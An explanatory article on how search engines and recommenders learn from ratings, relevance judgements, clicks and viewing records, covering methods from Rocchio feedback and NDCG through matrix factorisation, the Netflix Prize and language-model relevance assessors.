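# Learning from human preferences in recommendation, search ranking and information retrieval

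## How search engines and recommenders learn from people

Search engines, retrieval systems and recommenders determine which few items from a very large collection a person sees first. Their designers cannot specify in advance what each person will find useful, so they fit the systems to evidence about people, such as ratings, paid judges' assessments, clicks, and time spent reading or watching. Librarians and computer scientists worked out the basic methods in the 1960s, using collections of about a thousand documents. The large social media platforms now order their feeds using methods distantly derived from that work.

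A search engine takes a query, the few words that a person types into a box, and returns documents, ideally with the most helpful first. Information retrieval is the older and broader term. People called search engines "information retrieval systems" before the web, according to *TREC Lingo*, a glossary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Documents need not be text, and *The 34th Text REtrieval Conference* (Soboroff and Awad, 2026) includes tweets, medical records and video clips among them. Some retrieval systems now pass their results to a language model instead of a person, and the model writes an answer with citations. Four of the ten research tasks at the 2025 conference combined retrieval with text generation in roughly this way.

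A recommender works without a query, so it picks films, products or posts for a person mostly from the record of what that person and others did before. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University argues that a search term limits the results fairly tightly, whereas a platform has almost complete control over what it recommends. When a user specifies less, the results depend more on how well the system's designers have understood her preferences.

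### Gathering candidates, then ranking them

Scoring every item for every visitor would take far too long, so large systems work in two stages. The first, candidate generation, cuts the whole stock down to a short list, which the Knight essay puts at a few hundred items. This stage can be crude because it only has to select items, not order them. In the second stage, a slower and more careful model called a ranker scores each candidate for the user or query, and the system sorts the items by score. Platforms usually then adjust the order. For instance, they spread out posters and topics, because a feed in strict order of score tends to fill up with one or two favourite posters.

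*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) describes one neural network for each stage and calls the split the "classic two-stage information retrieval dichotomy". The split was in use by 1992, when an experimental mail system called Tapestry ran simple accept-or-reject filters on a central server and left the finer sorting to programs that looked only at the accepted messages. Otherwise, hundreds of users with dozens of filters each would have overloaded the server.

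The ranker can only reorder the items that the first stage, candidate generation, passes on. If that stage drops an item, the ranker doesn't score it, nobody sees it, and the data used to train the next ranker includes no reactions to it.

### Opinions, behaviour and proxies

Explicit feedback is an opinion that a person gives on request or by choice, such as four stars for a film. Implicit feedback is behaviour that designers read as a sign of preference, such as watching the film to the end. A rating is hard to misread but takes some effort to give. Viewing records accumulate without any effort from the viewer, but they can mislead, since a film may keep playing after she falls asleep. Some signals, such as likes, fall between the two. A like is an opinion given by choice, but platforms also count it as engagement, the general term for recorded reactions such as clicks, likes, replies,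 shares and time spent.

Economists draw a related distinction between stated and revealed preferences. Stated preferences are what people say they want or value when asked, as when a man tells a survey that he would like to read more foreign news. Revealed preferences are what an observer infers people want from their choices. If the same man opens the football story every morning, an observer may infer that he prefers football. Neither measure is necessarily accurate, because people misjudge and flatter themselves in surveys, and their choices also depend on what was on offer, how prominently it appeared, and how tired they were.

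A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of the goal its designers care about. For example, a restaurant owner who wants good service cannot measure it directly, so she measures how quickly the waiters clear the tables. Designers of recommenders have a similar problem. As the Knight First Amendment Institute essay explains, a company may want satisfied users, advertising revenue or even some civic good, but none of these goals helps an algorithm choose a post for one user at one moment, because nobody can trace the long-run effect of that single choice. Engagement is an attractive proxy because it can be measured for every post within seconds.

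Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the warning that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. If a restaurant owner pays waiters for each table they clear, they will start taking plates from people who are still eating.

### How to grade a ranking offline

Offline evaluation tests a ranker against stored judgements instead of live users. The usual measure is normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG). Järvelin and Kekäläinen developed it in *Cumulated Gain-Based Indicators of IR Performance* (2002) because common tests at the time treated relevance as yes or no, and counted a document as relevant even if it had only one pertinent sentence. An excellent system and a sloppy one could therefore get the same score. NDCG gives more credit for highly relevant documents than for marginal ones, and less credit for documents further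 down the ranking, because users are less likely to look at them.

Suppose an assessor has graded three pages for a query on a scale from 0 to 3. Page A gets 3, page B gets 2 and page C gets 0. A ranker puts them in the order B, C, A. In the form now in common use, each grade is divided by the base-2 logarithm of the position plus one:

| Position | Page | Grade | Divisor, log₂(position + 1) | Contribution |
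|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | 2 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | C | 0 | 1.58 | 0.00 |
| 3 | A | 3 | 2.00 | 1.50 |

The contributions add up to a discounted cumulative gain of 3.50. The best possible order, A, B, C, would give 3 + 1.26 + 0 = 4.26. Dividing the first sum by the second gives an NDCG of 0.82. Putting page A first and B last would raise it to 0.94.

The worst possible order of the same three pages, C, B, A, still scores 0.65, so an NDCG of 0.82 does not mean that the ranking is 82% correct. The formula also varies. Järvelin and Kekäläinen divided each grade by the logarithm of the position itself, except in the first position, where they left the grade unchanged. With base 2, this gives the first two positions equal weight, so swapping the top two results does not change the score. Many web search companies replace the grade with 2 to the power of the grade, minus one, which widens the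 gap between excellent and middling pages. Our B, C, A list then scores 0.73 instead of 0.82. Two NDCG scores are comparable only if they were calculated with the same formula and the same judgements.

Järvelin and Kekäläinen chose a logarithmic discount because they thought dividing by the position would reduce the value of low-ranked documents too steeply and make no allowance for patient users. With their discount, a document in place 1,024 keeps a tenth of its value. *A Theoretical Analysis of NDCG Type Ranking Measures* (2013) proves that as the list grows without limit, NDCG with a logarithmic discount approaches 1 for every ranker. It also shows that the measure can still consistently distinguish better rankers from worse ones, however close their scores. Researchers often score only the top few places, and write NDCG@10 for the first ten.

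### From relevance feedback to the ranked feed

The earliest of these methods improved one search at a time. Rocchio, working with the SMART retrieval system that Gerard Salton's group built at Cornell University, published experiments in 1965 on what researchers came to call relevance feedback. The user marks some of the first results as relevant or not relevant, and the system rewrites her query to match. Each document, and the query as well, is a vector, a list of numbers with one weight for each word. The rewriting is simple arithmetic:

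new query = α × old query + β × average of the relevant documents − γ × average of the nonrelevant documents

The textbook page *The Rocchio (1971) algorithm*, from the Stanford NLP Group, suggests 1, 0.75 and 0.15 as reasonable values for α, β and γ. Suppose someone searches for "jaguar" and marks pages about the animal as relevant and pages about the car as not relevant. If "habitat" has an average weight of 0.8 in the relevant pages and doesn't occur in the others, it enters the new query with a weight of 0.6 (0.75 × 0.8). If "engine" has an average weight of 0.9 in the rejected pages and doesn't occur in the relevant ones, its weight would be −0.135 (−0.15 × 0.9), but the method sets negative weights to zero. γ is low because positive feedback has turned out to be much more useful than negative feedback.

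Rocchio's results were very positive, but they came from a very small collection, and the method's benefit was easy to overestimate. Harman's *Relevance Feedback and Other Query Modification Techniques* explains that the improvement looks spectacular when the rankings before and after feedback are compared, partly because the documents the user has just marked as relevant move up, for example from places 1, 4 and 8 to places 1, 2 and 4, even though she has already read them. Researchers settled on removing the documents she had seen from both rankings before comparing them, which gave lower but more accurate scores.

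Comparing systems fairly also required shared data. In the 1960s, the librarian Cyril Cleverdon and his colleagues at Cranfield, in England, created the model for this: a fixed set of documents, a fixed set of requests, and relevance judgements, which are labels for how well each document answers a request. Voorhees (2007), in *TREC*, reports that this first test collection had 1,400 documents and 225 requests. By 1990, operators of commercial systems doubted that results on such small collections would apply to their own systems. The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which NIST has run since 1992, addressed this doubt with collections of around a million documents, on which many research groups compared their systems.

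The approach seems to have worked. The SMART group kept a frozen copy of its system from each of the first eight conferences and ran every copy on every year's collection. The late versions scored about twice as high as the earliest. These results come from one group's system, but Voorhees reports that they followed the same trend as other groups' results. She also says that success on a test collection is necessary but not sufficient for helping people with real tasks.

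A relevance judgement applies one assessor's verdict to every reader. That may be adequate for a factual query, but it fails badly for jokes or films. Tapestry, a system built at the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center, let people record their reactions to documents so that other people's filters could use them. *Using Collaborative Filtering to Weave an Information Tapestry* (Goldberg, Nichols and colleagues, 1992) called this collaborative filtering, the name still used. A reaction could be an opinion or simply an action, such as replying to a message. A reader with no time for a busy newsgroup could ask for every message to which Smith, Jones or O'Brien had replied, on the theory that those three replied to the interesting ones. This was implicit feedback in working software, but the reader had to know whose reactions to trust.

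The GroupLens system for Usenet discussion groups, described in *GroupLens* (Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues, 1994), removed that requirement. Readers rated articles from 1 to 5, and for each pair of readers the system computed a correlation, between −1 and 1, over the articles both had rated. To predict one reader's rating of a new article, it combined other readers' ratings of that article, each weighted by the correlation. In the paper's example, Ken has always agreed with Meg and tended to disagree with Lee. Meg liked the new article and Lee did not, so both ratings raise Ken's predicted rating. The calculation also adjusts for differences in how people use the scale. If two people's ratings correlate perfectly but one gives only 3s to 5s and the other only 1s to 3s, a 5 from the first becomes a predicted 3 for the second. Since then, collaborative filtering has usually meant predicting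 one person's taste from the recorded tastes of many others.

Early evidence for GroupLens was limited. All four participants in the Minnesota pilot said that the predictions came to match their interests fairly well after a start-up period. Miller, Riedl and Konstan later ran an improved version for seven weeks with 250 users and more than 20,000 articles. The concerns that Resnick and colleagues raised in the 1994 paper are the part of it that holds up best. They expected readers to supply too few ratings, because rating takes effort and mainly helps other people. An article with a few bad early ratings might never reach the readers who would have liked it. Readers who see only what one system recommends produce a biased sample for judging any other system. A community might also break up into tribes if everyone reads only what like-minded people choose. Resnick and colleagues also logged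 how long people spent on each article, but did not yet use these times.

Companies soon made more use of people's behaviour. In the late 1990s Amazon launched the first widely known large recommender, which suggested products that other buyers of an item had also bought. Netflix launched its own recommender in 2000. In web search, Thorsten Joachims of Cornell showed in 2002 how to train a ranker on clicks. Ratings were prominent once more in the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest that opened in 2006 to predict how people would rate films.

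Social media platforms were late to learn their rankings from users' behavior. In 2010 Facebook still ordered its feed by a formula with weights that engineers had set by hand, and Twitter showed posts largely in chronological order until 2016. Platforms then began to rank posts by machine-learned predictions of engagement, and TikTok, launched in 2016, made these predictions the core of its product. The volume of behavioral data, far greater than surveys or star ratings could collect, helps explain the change. According to an estimate in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years and skips half the videos leaves a record of over half a million reactions.

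The predictions are still poor for any single post. According to the same essay's figures from the early 2020s, users engaged with fewer than 1% of recommended posts on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok. Someone who scrolls past hundreds of posts will not react even to most of those she enjoys, so these low rates are weaker evidence against the rankers than they seem. For the same reason, her recorded reactions provide little information about the great majority of what she saw.

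Sixty years of this work leave three questions. How does a system use scattered ratings, judgements and clicks to rank items that nobody has rated yet? How reliable are those signals, given that people rate few items, click on whatever is at the top and watch things they later regret? Once companies had built systems that could raise almost any metric their engineers chose, which metrics did they choose, and how did those choices affect users?

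## Ratings and relevance judgements

Explicit feedback comes mainly from users of a recommender, who rate items for themselves, and from assessors, who judge documents on behalf of everyone who might type a given query. Both ratings and judgements are scarce. In the data that Netflix released to researchers in 2006, about 500,000 customers had given 100 million ratings to 17,000 films. Those ratings covered little more than 1% of the possible pairs of customer and film, so a recommender had to estimate the rest.

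### Matrix factorisation

GroupLens estimated a missing rating by finding other readers whose ratings resembled the user's. During the 2000s many designers moved to matrix factorisation, which *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) describes in detail. The ratings form a table with a row for each user and a column for each film, and nearly all of it is blank. The method gives every user a short list of numbers, the user vector, and every film a list of the same length, the item vector. It chooses the numbers so that combining a user's list with a film's list comes close to each known rating. The same calculation then estimates the missing ones.

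Each position in the lists is a factor, and systems typically use 20 to 100 of them. Suppose a system has only two, and the first happens to measure romance and the second spectacle. A film's numbers represent how much of each it has, and a user's numbers show how much she likes each, with negative numbers for dislike. The system multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results, which gives the dot product of the two vectors.

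Much of a rating has nothing to do with individual taste, since some films are widely liked and some people are harsh critics. Koren and colleagues therefore start from averages. In their example the average rating of all films is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* tends to get 0.5 more than that, and a user called Joe tends to give 0.3 less, so the starting estimate is 3.9. The dot product then adjusts it. If *Titanic* has the vector (0.8, 0.4) and Joe, who dislikes romance, has (−0.7, 0.4), the prediction is:

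3.9 + (−0.7 × 0.8) + (0.4 × 0.4) = 3.9 − 0.56 + 0.16 = 3.5 stars

To find the vectors, the system starts from arbitrary values and looks for ones that make the following quantity as small as possible, summed over the known ratings only:

(actual rating − predicted rating)² + λ × (sum of the squares of all the numbers fitted for that user and that film)

The first part is the squared error. The second is regularisation, a penalty on large numbers whose strength designers set through λ. Without the penalty, a system with fifty factors could fit a user's only three ratings exactly in countless ways, most of which would give absurd predictions for a fourth film. The penalty keeps the numbers close to zero unless larger ones reduce the squared error enough to outweigh it, so predictions for a new user stay close to the averages.

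A common way to do the fitting, stochastic gradient descent, goes through the ratings one at a time. Suppose Joe gives *Titanic* 4 stars, so that the prediction of 3.5 was too low by 0.5. The system changes each number in Joe's vector by

learning rate × (error × *Titanic*'s matching number − λ × Joe's current number)

and changes *Titanic*'s vector by the same rule with the roles exchanged. With the learning rate and λ both set to 0.1, and the averages held fixed for simplicity, the step looks like this:

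| | Romance, before | Romance, after | Spectacle, before | Spectacle, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe | −0.70 | −0.65 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| *Titanic* | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.42 |

The prediction rises from 3.50 to 3.58. The step is deliberately small because the system will pass over the whole set of ratings many times. *Titanic*'s vector has changed too, which changes the film's predicted rating for every other user. This is how Joe's taste influences their recommendations.

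Another method, alternating least squares, holds the film vectors fixed while it solves for the user vectors, then does the reverse, and repeats. Koren and colleagues recommend it when the work can be spread over many machines, or when the data are implicit feedback, such as viewing records. In viewing records, not having watched a film also counts as weak evidence, so the calculation must include every pair of user and film.

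The system learns the factors without preassigned meanings. In the Netflix data, the first factor separated lowbrow comedies and horror films for young men from serious films with strong female leads, and the second separated quirky independent films from mainstream formula. *Annie Hall* and *Citizen Kane* had similar values on these two factors, but the third separated them. A label such as "romance" is a reader's interpretation of a pattern in who liked which films. The method also has no data for a new film that nobody has rated, a difficulty known as the cold start problem.

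### The Netflix Prize

Matrix factorisation owes much of its reputation to the Netflix Prize, which offered a million dollars to the first team to predict customers' ratings 10% more accurately than Netflix's own system, Cinematch. Netflix measured accuracy by root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error, so one error of two stars counted as much as four errors of one star. Cinematch scored 0.9514, and Koren and colleagues give the target as 0.8563, a reduction of just under a tenth of a star.

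Teams trained their models on the 100 million published ratings, then predicted another 2.8 million whose star values Netflix had withheld. According to Caltech's *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks*, Netflix had randomly split these 2.8 million ratings into a quiz set and a test set without revealing which ratings were in which, and teams could submit predictions once a day. Netflix used the quiz set for the public leaderboard and the test set to award the prize, so a team could not win by adjusting its model to the leaderboard.

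Progress was quick at first. The team of Koren, Bell and Volinsky had improved on Cinematch by 8.43% by late 2007, and by 9.46% in 2008 after joining with a second team. The last half a percentage point took until the summer of 2009, when two alliances tied with improvements of 10.06%. The prize went to the one that had submitted its entry 20 minutes earlier, as IEEE Spectrum's *Million Dollar Netflix Prize Won* recounts.

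Netflix never deployed the full winning system, which blended hundreds of models. Amatriain (2013), who worked at Netflix, explains in *Big & Personal* that the extra accuracy did not seem worth the engineering effort. Netflix did adopt two models from the 2007 entry: matrix factorisation, with an RMSE of 0.8914, and a restricted Boltzmann machine, a kind of neural network, with an RMSE of 0.8990. A simple blend of the two scored 0.88, about 7.5% better than Cinematch and three quarters of the improvement the prize required. Netflix still had to adapt both models, because their inventors had built them for a fixed set of 100 million ratings, while Netflix had more than 5 billion and was constantly receiving new ones.

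Amatriain's other reason was that the company's goal had changed. He describes predicting ratings as a proxy for good recommendation, chosen because it was easier to measure. *The Netflix Recommender System* (Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, 2015) explains that when Netflix posted DVDs, a star rating was the main sign that a customer had watched the film. Once it streamed video, it could record what each member watched, when, on which device and how intensively, as well as which recommendations they ignored. Experiments with these data convinced the company that there were much better ways to help people find something to watch than showing them the videos with the highest predicted ratings.

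The contest succeeded at the task it set. It produced methods that researchers still teach and a dataset far larger than any they had worked with before. But reducing RMSE by the last few hundredths took years of work and had little to do with whether a member would find something to watch that evening.

### From stars to thumbs

In 2017 Netflix dropped stars altogether and asked members for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The company gave two reasons, and they are quite different.

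People may well rate a film differently if they believe they are reviewing it for the public than if they believe they are teaching a system their own taste. Netflix's *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs* explains that members were used to shops and review sites, where the stars beside a product show the average of everyone's ratings. Many read Netflix's stars the same way, although they showed a personal prediction. Thumbs made the purpose clearer, and in tests members gave three times as many ratings.

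The second reason is that users' ratings did not match what they watched. Todd Yellin, Netflix's vice-president of product, said at a press briefing that Variety reported in 2017 that users would give documentaries five stars and silly films three, yet watch the silly films more often. Netflix had by then collected over 10 billion star ratings, and more than half of its members had rated over 50 titles. Yellin said the company had nevertheless made ratings less important because "the implicit signal of your behavior is more important".

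The finding is easy to believe, but Netflix's conclusion from it is more open to question. Someone who gives a comedy three stars and a documentary five may be honestly reporting how good the films were and still watch more comedies, because people have more tired evenings than attentive ones. The ratings look wrong only if they are meant to predict viewing, which is what Netflix needed them for.

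The threefold rise in ratings overstates the gain in information, because each thumb carries less information than a star rating. A five-star rating carries at most about 2.3 bits, compared with at most one bit for a thumbs up or down. Three thumbs can therefore carry only slightly more information than one star rating. How much is lost in practice depends on whether people can consistently tell three stars from four.

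### Asking the same person twice

Asking people to rate the same thing again tests how consistent their ratings are. *Recommending And Evaluating Choices In A Virtual Community Of Use* (Hill, Stead and colleagues, 1995) describes an early film recommender run by email from Bellcore, a telephone research company. Participants received a list of 500 films and scored those they had seen from 1 to 10. By May 1994 the system held more than 55,000 ratings from 291 people. Six weeks after their first ratings, 22 of them rated films again, and the two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.83.

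Two reports of the same opinion that correlate at 0.83 are fairly consistent, but their inconsistency limits how well any recommender can predict them. Even a system that predicted the underlying opinion perfectly could expect a correlation of only about 0.91, the square root of 0.83, with either report.

In *I Like It... I Like It Not*, Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver (2009) ran a larger test in which 118 people rated 100 films on three occasions. The second session came at least a day after the first, and the third at least fifteen days after that. Measured by root-mean-square error, as in the Netflix Prize, the differences between a person's own ratings ranged from 0.557 to 0.8156, depending on which sessions were compared and how films that someone rated only once were treated. People were most consistent about films they loved or hated and less consistent in the middle of the scale, which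 offers some support for Netflix's later decision to drop the middle ratings.

Researchers call the limit that such noise places on accuracy the "magic barrier". Amatriain later suggested that it was relatively close to the prize threshold, and that this may be why the last fractions of improvement took so much effort. His figures probably overstate how close it was, because the difference between two ratings contains the noise of both, and a recommender has to match only one. If the noise is independent from one session to the next, the limit for a perfect recommender would be the measured difference divided by √2, or between 0.39 and 0.58, well below the prize threshold of 0.8563. The true limit is unknown, because Netflix's ratings may have been noisier than those in the experiment. They accumulated over years, and household members often shared an account.

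### Ratings that follow other ratings

This kind of noise at least averages out over many people. A bias that pushes everyone in the same direction is more troublesome, and the number shown on the screen can cause one.

In *Is seeing believing?*, Dan Cosley and his colleagues tested whether displayed predictions influence users' ratings on MovieLens, a film recommender run by the GroupLens researchers. Users rated films while the page showed a predicted rating, which Cosley's team had in some cases raised or lowered by a star. Users shifted their ratings towards the number shown, whether or not it was accurate. Users of the distorted system were less satisfied with it, so they noticed on some level that something was wrong, but their ratings still shifted.

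A decade later, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013) tested the question in the laboratory in *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*. In two of their three experiments, people rated a television programme immediately after watching it. Their ratings still moved towards the system's prediction, and moved further when the researchers had distorted the prediction more, so forgetfulness cannot explain the result. The effect was weaker when participants had reason to think the system unreliable, which suggests that they treated the prediction as information about the programme and were not simply drawn to the last number they had seen.

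This affects training as well as measurement. If a system displays a wrong prediction and then trains on a rating that leans towards it, the rating will partly confirm the mistake.

Other people's votes have a similar influence. Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor ran a five-month experiment on a news site where readers vote on one another's comments, covering 101,281 comments according to MIT News. They gave some new comments an artificial up-vote, gave others a down-vote and left the rest alone, choosing at random so that quality could not explain any later difference. The first reader to see a comment with the fake up-vote was 32% more likely to vote for it, and final scores for these comments were 25% higher (Taylor, 2013, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*). The down-vote had no lasting effect because some readers followed it and others voted to correct it, and the two responses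 cancelled out.

Taylor and his colleagues also found little sign that the fake votes had merely attracted more generous voters. The same people cast a larger share of their votes as up-votes, so at least part of the effect was a change of opinion.

Herding is not universal, however. *Culling the Herd* describes an experiment in which researchers manipulated the number of "likes" displayed beside films in a video rental menu. Over 24 weeks, 22,043 users rented films from the menu at prices between $1.30 and $5.20. Displaying more likes did lead to more rentals, but the effect of a false count did not build on itself. The contrast with the news site makes sense, because voting on a stranger's comment is free and voters have little else to go on, whereas someone about to pay five dollars for a well-known film may have heard about it from friends or can look up a review. Herding is therefore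 likely to be worst for new and obscure items, for which a recommender also has the fewest ratings to correct it.

### The ratings nobody gives

Both problems concern ratings that people gave. Missing ratings cause a separate problem, because people choose what to rate. They watch films they expect to like, and they are more likely to rate one that moved them. Matrix factorisation, as described above, learns only from the known ratings and treats them as a fair sample of all the ratings people could have given.

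Suppose a hundred people hear a song, of whom 20 would give it five stars and 80 would give it two. Half of the 20 leave a rating, but only 5% of the 80 do. The system receives ten fives and four twos, which average 4.1, although the average opinion of all hundred listeners is 2.6.

In *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (2007), Benjamin Marlin, Richard Zemel and their co-authors worked with Yahoo! Music to measure how far real ratings depart from a fair sample. They had 5,400 listeners, who had already rated songs of their own choosing on the service, each rate ten songs picked at random from a set of 1,000. Low ratings were far more common for the random songs, and high ones much rarer. In an accompanying survey, nearly 65% of listeners said that their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it.

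In the Netflix Prize, both the published ratings and the hidden ones used for scoring came from films that customers had chosen to watch and rate. A low RMSE therefore meant that a model could predict how people would rate films they had picked. Recommending also requires judging films that people have not picked, including many they would dislike. Statisticians can partly correct for this difference by giving more weight to the kinds of rating that people seldom leave, if they can estimate how often people leave them.

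Missing ratings can also be informative, because choosing to rate a war film, for example, is some evidence of a person's taste. Koren and colleagues improved their predictions by adding to each user's vector a term that depends only on which films the user had rated, regardless of how many stars they gave.

### Assessors and their disagreements

Search engines avoid self-selection by deciding in advance what people will judge. An assessor gets a query and a document and assigns a grade using written definitions. On a typical four-point scale, 0 means the page is irrelevant, 1 means it is on the right subject but does not answer the query, and 3 means it is devoted to the answer. Commercial search companies pay large numbers of raters to do this.

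Assessors cannot read a million documents for every query, so the organisers of TREC collect the top results of every competing system into a pool and have assessors judge only those. Documents outside the pool count as irrelevant. This assumption is reasonable if the competing systems are varied enough, since a relevant document is likely to appear near the top of at least one list. But a later system of a new kind may get no credit for finding relevant documents that no earlier system ranked highly.

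Assessors also disagree widely about which documents are relevant. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (1998), Voorhees took nearly fifty TREC queries and had two more assessors judge a sample of the documents already judged by the person who wrote each query. For each pair of assessors, she divided the number of documents both called relevant by the number at least one called relevant, and got between 0.42 and 0.49. At that level of overlap, two assessors who each mark 100 documents as relevant have only about 60 to 65 in common.

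This looked like a serious objection to the Cranfield approach, so Voorhees tested whether it mattered for TREC's purpose. She built many thousands of alternative answer keys, choosing at random for each query which of the three assessors' judgements to use, and scored 33 retrieval systems against each key. The scores changed considerably, but the order of the systems hardly did. The average correlation between two orderings was 0.938 on Kendall's tau, which equals 1 when the orderings are identical. The 33 systems form 528 pairs, so a value of 0.938 means that only about 16 pairs switch places.

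The explanation is that one assessor's strictness hurts all systems about equally, and idiosyncratic choices average out over fifty queries. Either condition can fail, and two systems may well switch places if they are nearly equal or retrieve very different kinds of document. The result also covers only comparisons between systems. A ranker trained on the same judgements has to learn from each label separately, and a rare query may have no other labels to offset a wrong one.

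Assessors disagree partly because they use the grades differently. One may grade a page "highly relevant" and another "relevant", even when they agree about which of two pages is better. Ben Carterette and three colleagues at Microsoft Research studied this in *Here or There* (2008). Their assessors sometimes graded pages one at a time and sometimes chose the better of two pages shown side by side for a query. They agreed more often when choosing between pages, and each choice took less time than a grade.

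The drawback of comparisons is that ten pages need only ten grades but form 45 pairs. Carterette and his colleagues found, however, that preferences were almost always transitive, meaning that an assessor who preferred A to B and B to C also preferred A to C. A computer can therefore infer many of the answers, so ten pages need about 25 comparisons at most. That is still more judgements than grading requires, though each is quicker and more reliable. Comparisons also cannot show that both pages are useless, so assessors need some way to reject a page outright. Each comparison produces a preference pair, which records that one item should rank above another for a given query or user, and rankers can learn from these pairs directly.

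### Language models as assessors

Since 2023, researchers and search companies have increasingly used language models instead of human assessors to judge relevance. The model receives the query, the document and instructions much like those given to a human assessor, and returns a grade. It costs far less than a human assessor and can label every document in a pool.

Most studies measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance. If two judges agree on 80% of documents and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 0.6. *Large Language Models Can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas and colleagues at Microsoft, 2024) compared a model's labels with older TREC judgements and found kappa values from 0.20 to 0.64, depending on the wording of the instructions. Even simple paraphrases changed the result. The highest value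 is as good as human labellers usually achieve, but 0.20 is poor agreement.

The most thorough comparison of human and automatic judgements took place at TREC in 2024, on a task that combined retrieval with text generation. NIST's assessors judged documents in the usual way, and UMBRELA, an open-source tool that prompts a language model for grades, judged them too. Upadhyay and colleagues (2024) report in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* that the two sets of judgements produced very similar rankings of the 77 entries from 19 teams, with a Kendall's tau of about 0.89. The assessors graded more strictly than UMBRELA. Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that automatic labels could replace manual ones for comparing systems in this way.

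The results with language model assessors resemble Voorhees's finding that individual labels differ while the ordering of systems stays the same. But her result depended on the assessors' errors being unrelated to the systems they were judging. Language models do not meet that condition when the systems also contain language models, as most strong rankers now do.

In the extreme case of circular evaluation, a search system asks a model to grade its first hundred results and sorts them by grade, and the evaluation then uses the same model with the same instructions. The ranking will get a perfect NDCG of 1, whatever a human reader would think of it. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) lists this circularity among the ways automatic evaluation becomes invalid. Clarke and Dietz, in *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024), showed how easily a system could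 exploit the 2024 evaluation by submitting one designed to do so. *Judging the Judges* (2025) describes a run of this kind that consistently scored higher under automatic judgements than under manual ones.

*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) found that language models used as judges favoured the results of rankers built on language models, even without anyone trying to game the evaluation. The judges also had trouble detecting small differences between systems, but there was no sign that they preferred text written by AI. Clarke and Dietz argue more broadly that an automatic judge is another ranker, because it too assigns scores to documents, and that no ranker can serve as the standard for the others. In their view, only a person with a real task can say whether a document helped. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) gives some support to the claim that a judge is a ranker, since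 it uses existing rankers as judges and compares them with UMBRELA.

Human judgements are also an imperfect standard. A paid assessor usually has no real task of her own and has to guess what a stranger meant by a three-word query. But she is independent of the system under test. Using several judges built on language models does not make up for a lack of that independence, because they may agree by making the same mistake. Fröbe and colleagues state the relevant finding in the title of a 2025 paper, *Large Language Model Relevance Assessors Agree with One Another More Than with Human Assessors*.

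LLM judges tend to overrate documents. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) examines this tendency, which fits the finding from TREC that people were stricter. Alaofi and colleagues (2024) found that models were more likely to call a passage relevant if it contained the words of the query, even when the passage was of no use. Search engines have long had the same weakness, and web publishers have long known how to exploit it. Better instructions help somewhat. According to *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments* (2026), labels improve when the model gets a formal statement of what the searcher wants to know instead of the query alone. Someone who knows what the searcher wanted still has to write that statement.

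Many of the published agreement figures come from models that are now two or more generations old, and current ones would probably make fewer obvious errors. The objection about circularity would still apply, because designers also build the newer models into their rankers. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* recommends keeping any model that may be part of a system out of that system's evaluation, except in work on efficiency. Engineers who want a small, fast ranker to reproduce the results of a large, slow one should measure its agreement with the large model.

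## Clicks, reading time and watch time as signs of preference

A search engine can record what searchers do with its results, and searchers know what they wanted, whereas assessors and language models have to guess. In 2002, Joachims's *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* proposed training rankers on these records instead of on experts' judgements. Users were rarely willing to rate results, but the major search engines already received millions of queries a day. Data from their logs cost almost nothing and were current, while a set of judgements could be years old.

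Recording clicks is simple. The search engine gives each query a number and stores it with the words typed and the list of results shown. Each link on the page leads first to the engine's server, which records the click with the query number, then forwards the user to the page she chose. She does no extra work and notices no delay.

A user's behaviour is limited evidence of her preferences because nobody has asked her what they are. She clicks before she has read the page, so a click shows only that the title and a line or two of text looked worth opening. She may have disliked some of the links she did not click and never seen others.

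### From clicks to preference pairs

The simplest approach is to count each click as a vote for the page. Joachims gives evidence against this from LASER, a search engine for the website of Carnegie Mellon's School of Computer Science. Its developers ran three ranking methods that human judges found to differ substantially in quality. Over about 1,400 queries, the average position of the links users clicked was almost the same for all three, between 6.0 and 6.3. Users seem to have clicked the most promising links in each list, however good the list was overall.

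Joachims therefore read clicks as comparisons. In his example, a user searches for "support vector machine", gets ten links and clicks on the first, third and seventh. Those clicks do not prove that any of the three pages is relevant. But if she read down from the top, she saw link 2 and skipped it before clicking on link 3, which suggests that she preferred 3 to 2. By the same reasoning, she preferred link 7 to links 2, 4, 5 and 6, so her three clicks give five preference pairs.

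The general rule is to prefer each clicked result to every unclicked result above it. In symbols, if C is the set of clicked positions, the item at position i should rank above the item at position j whenever i is in C, j is not in C, and j is less than i.

The rule produces no pair in which link 1 is preferred, because no link ranks above it. It also leaves out links 8, 9 and 10, which she may never have reached, and does not compare the three clicked links with one another. Each pair shows only a probable preference, because she may not have read from top to bottom, and the titles and extracts may not have told her enough to choose sensibly.

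### What people look at before they click

Joachims, Granka and colleagues used eye tracking to test the assumption about reading order in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005). *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2007) gives a fuller analysis of the same experiments.

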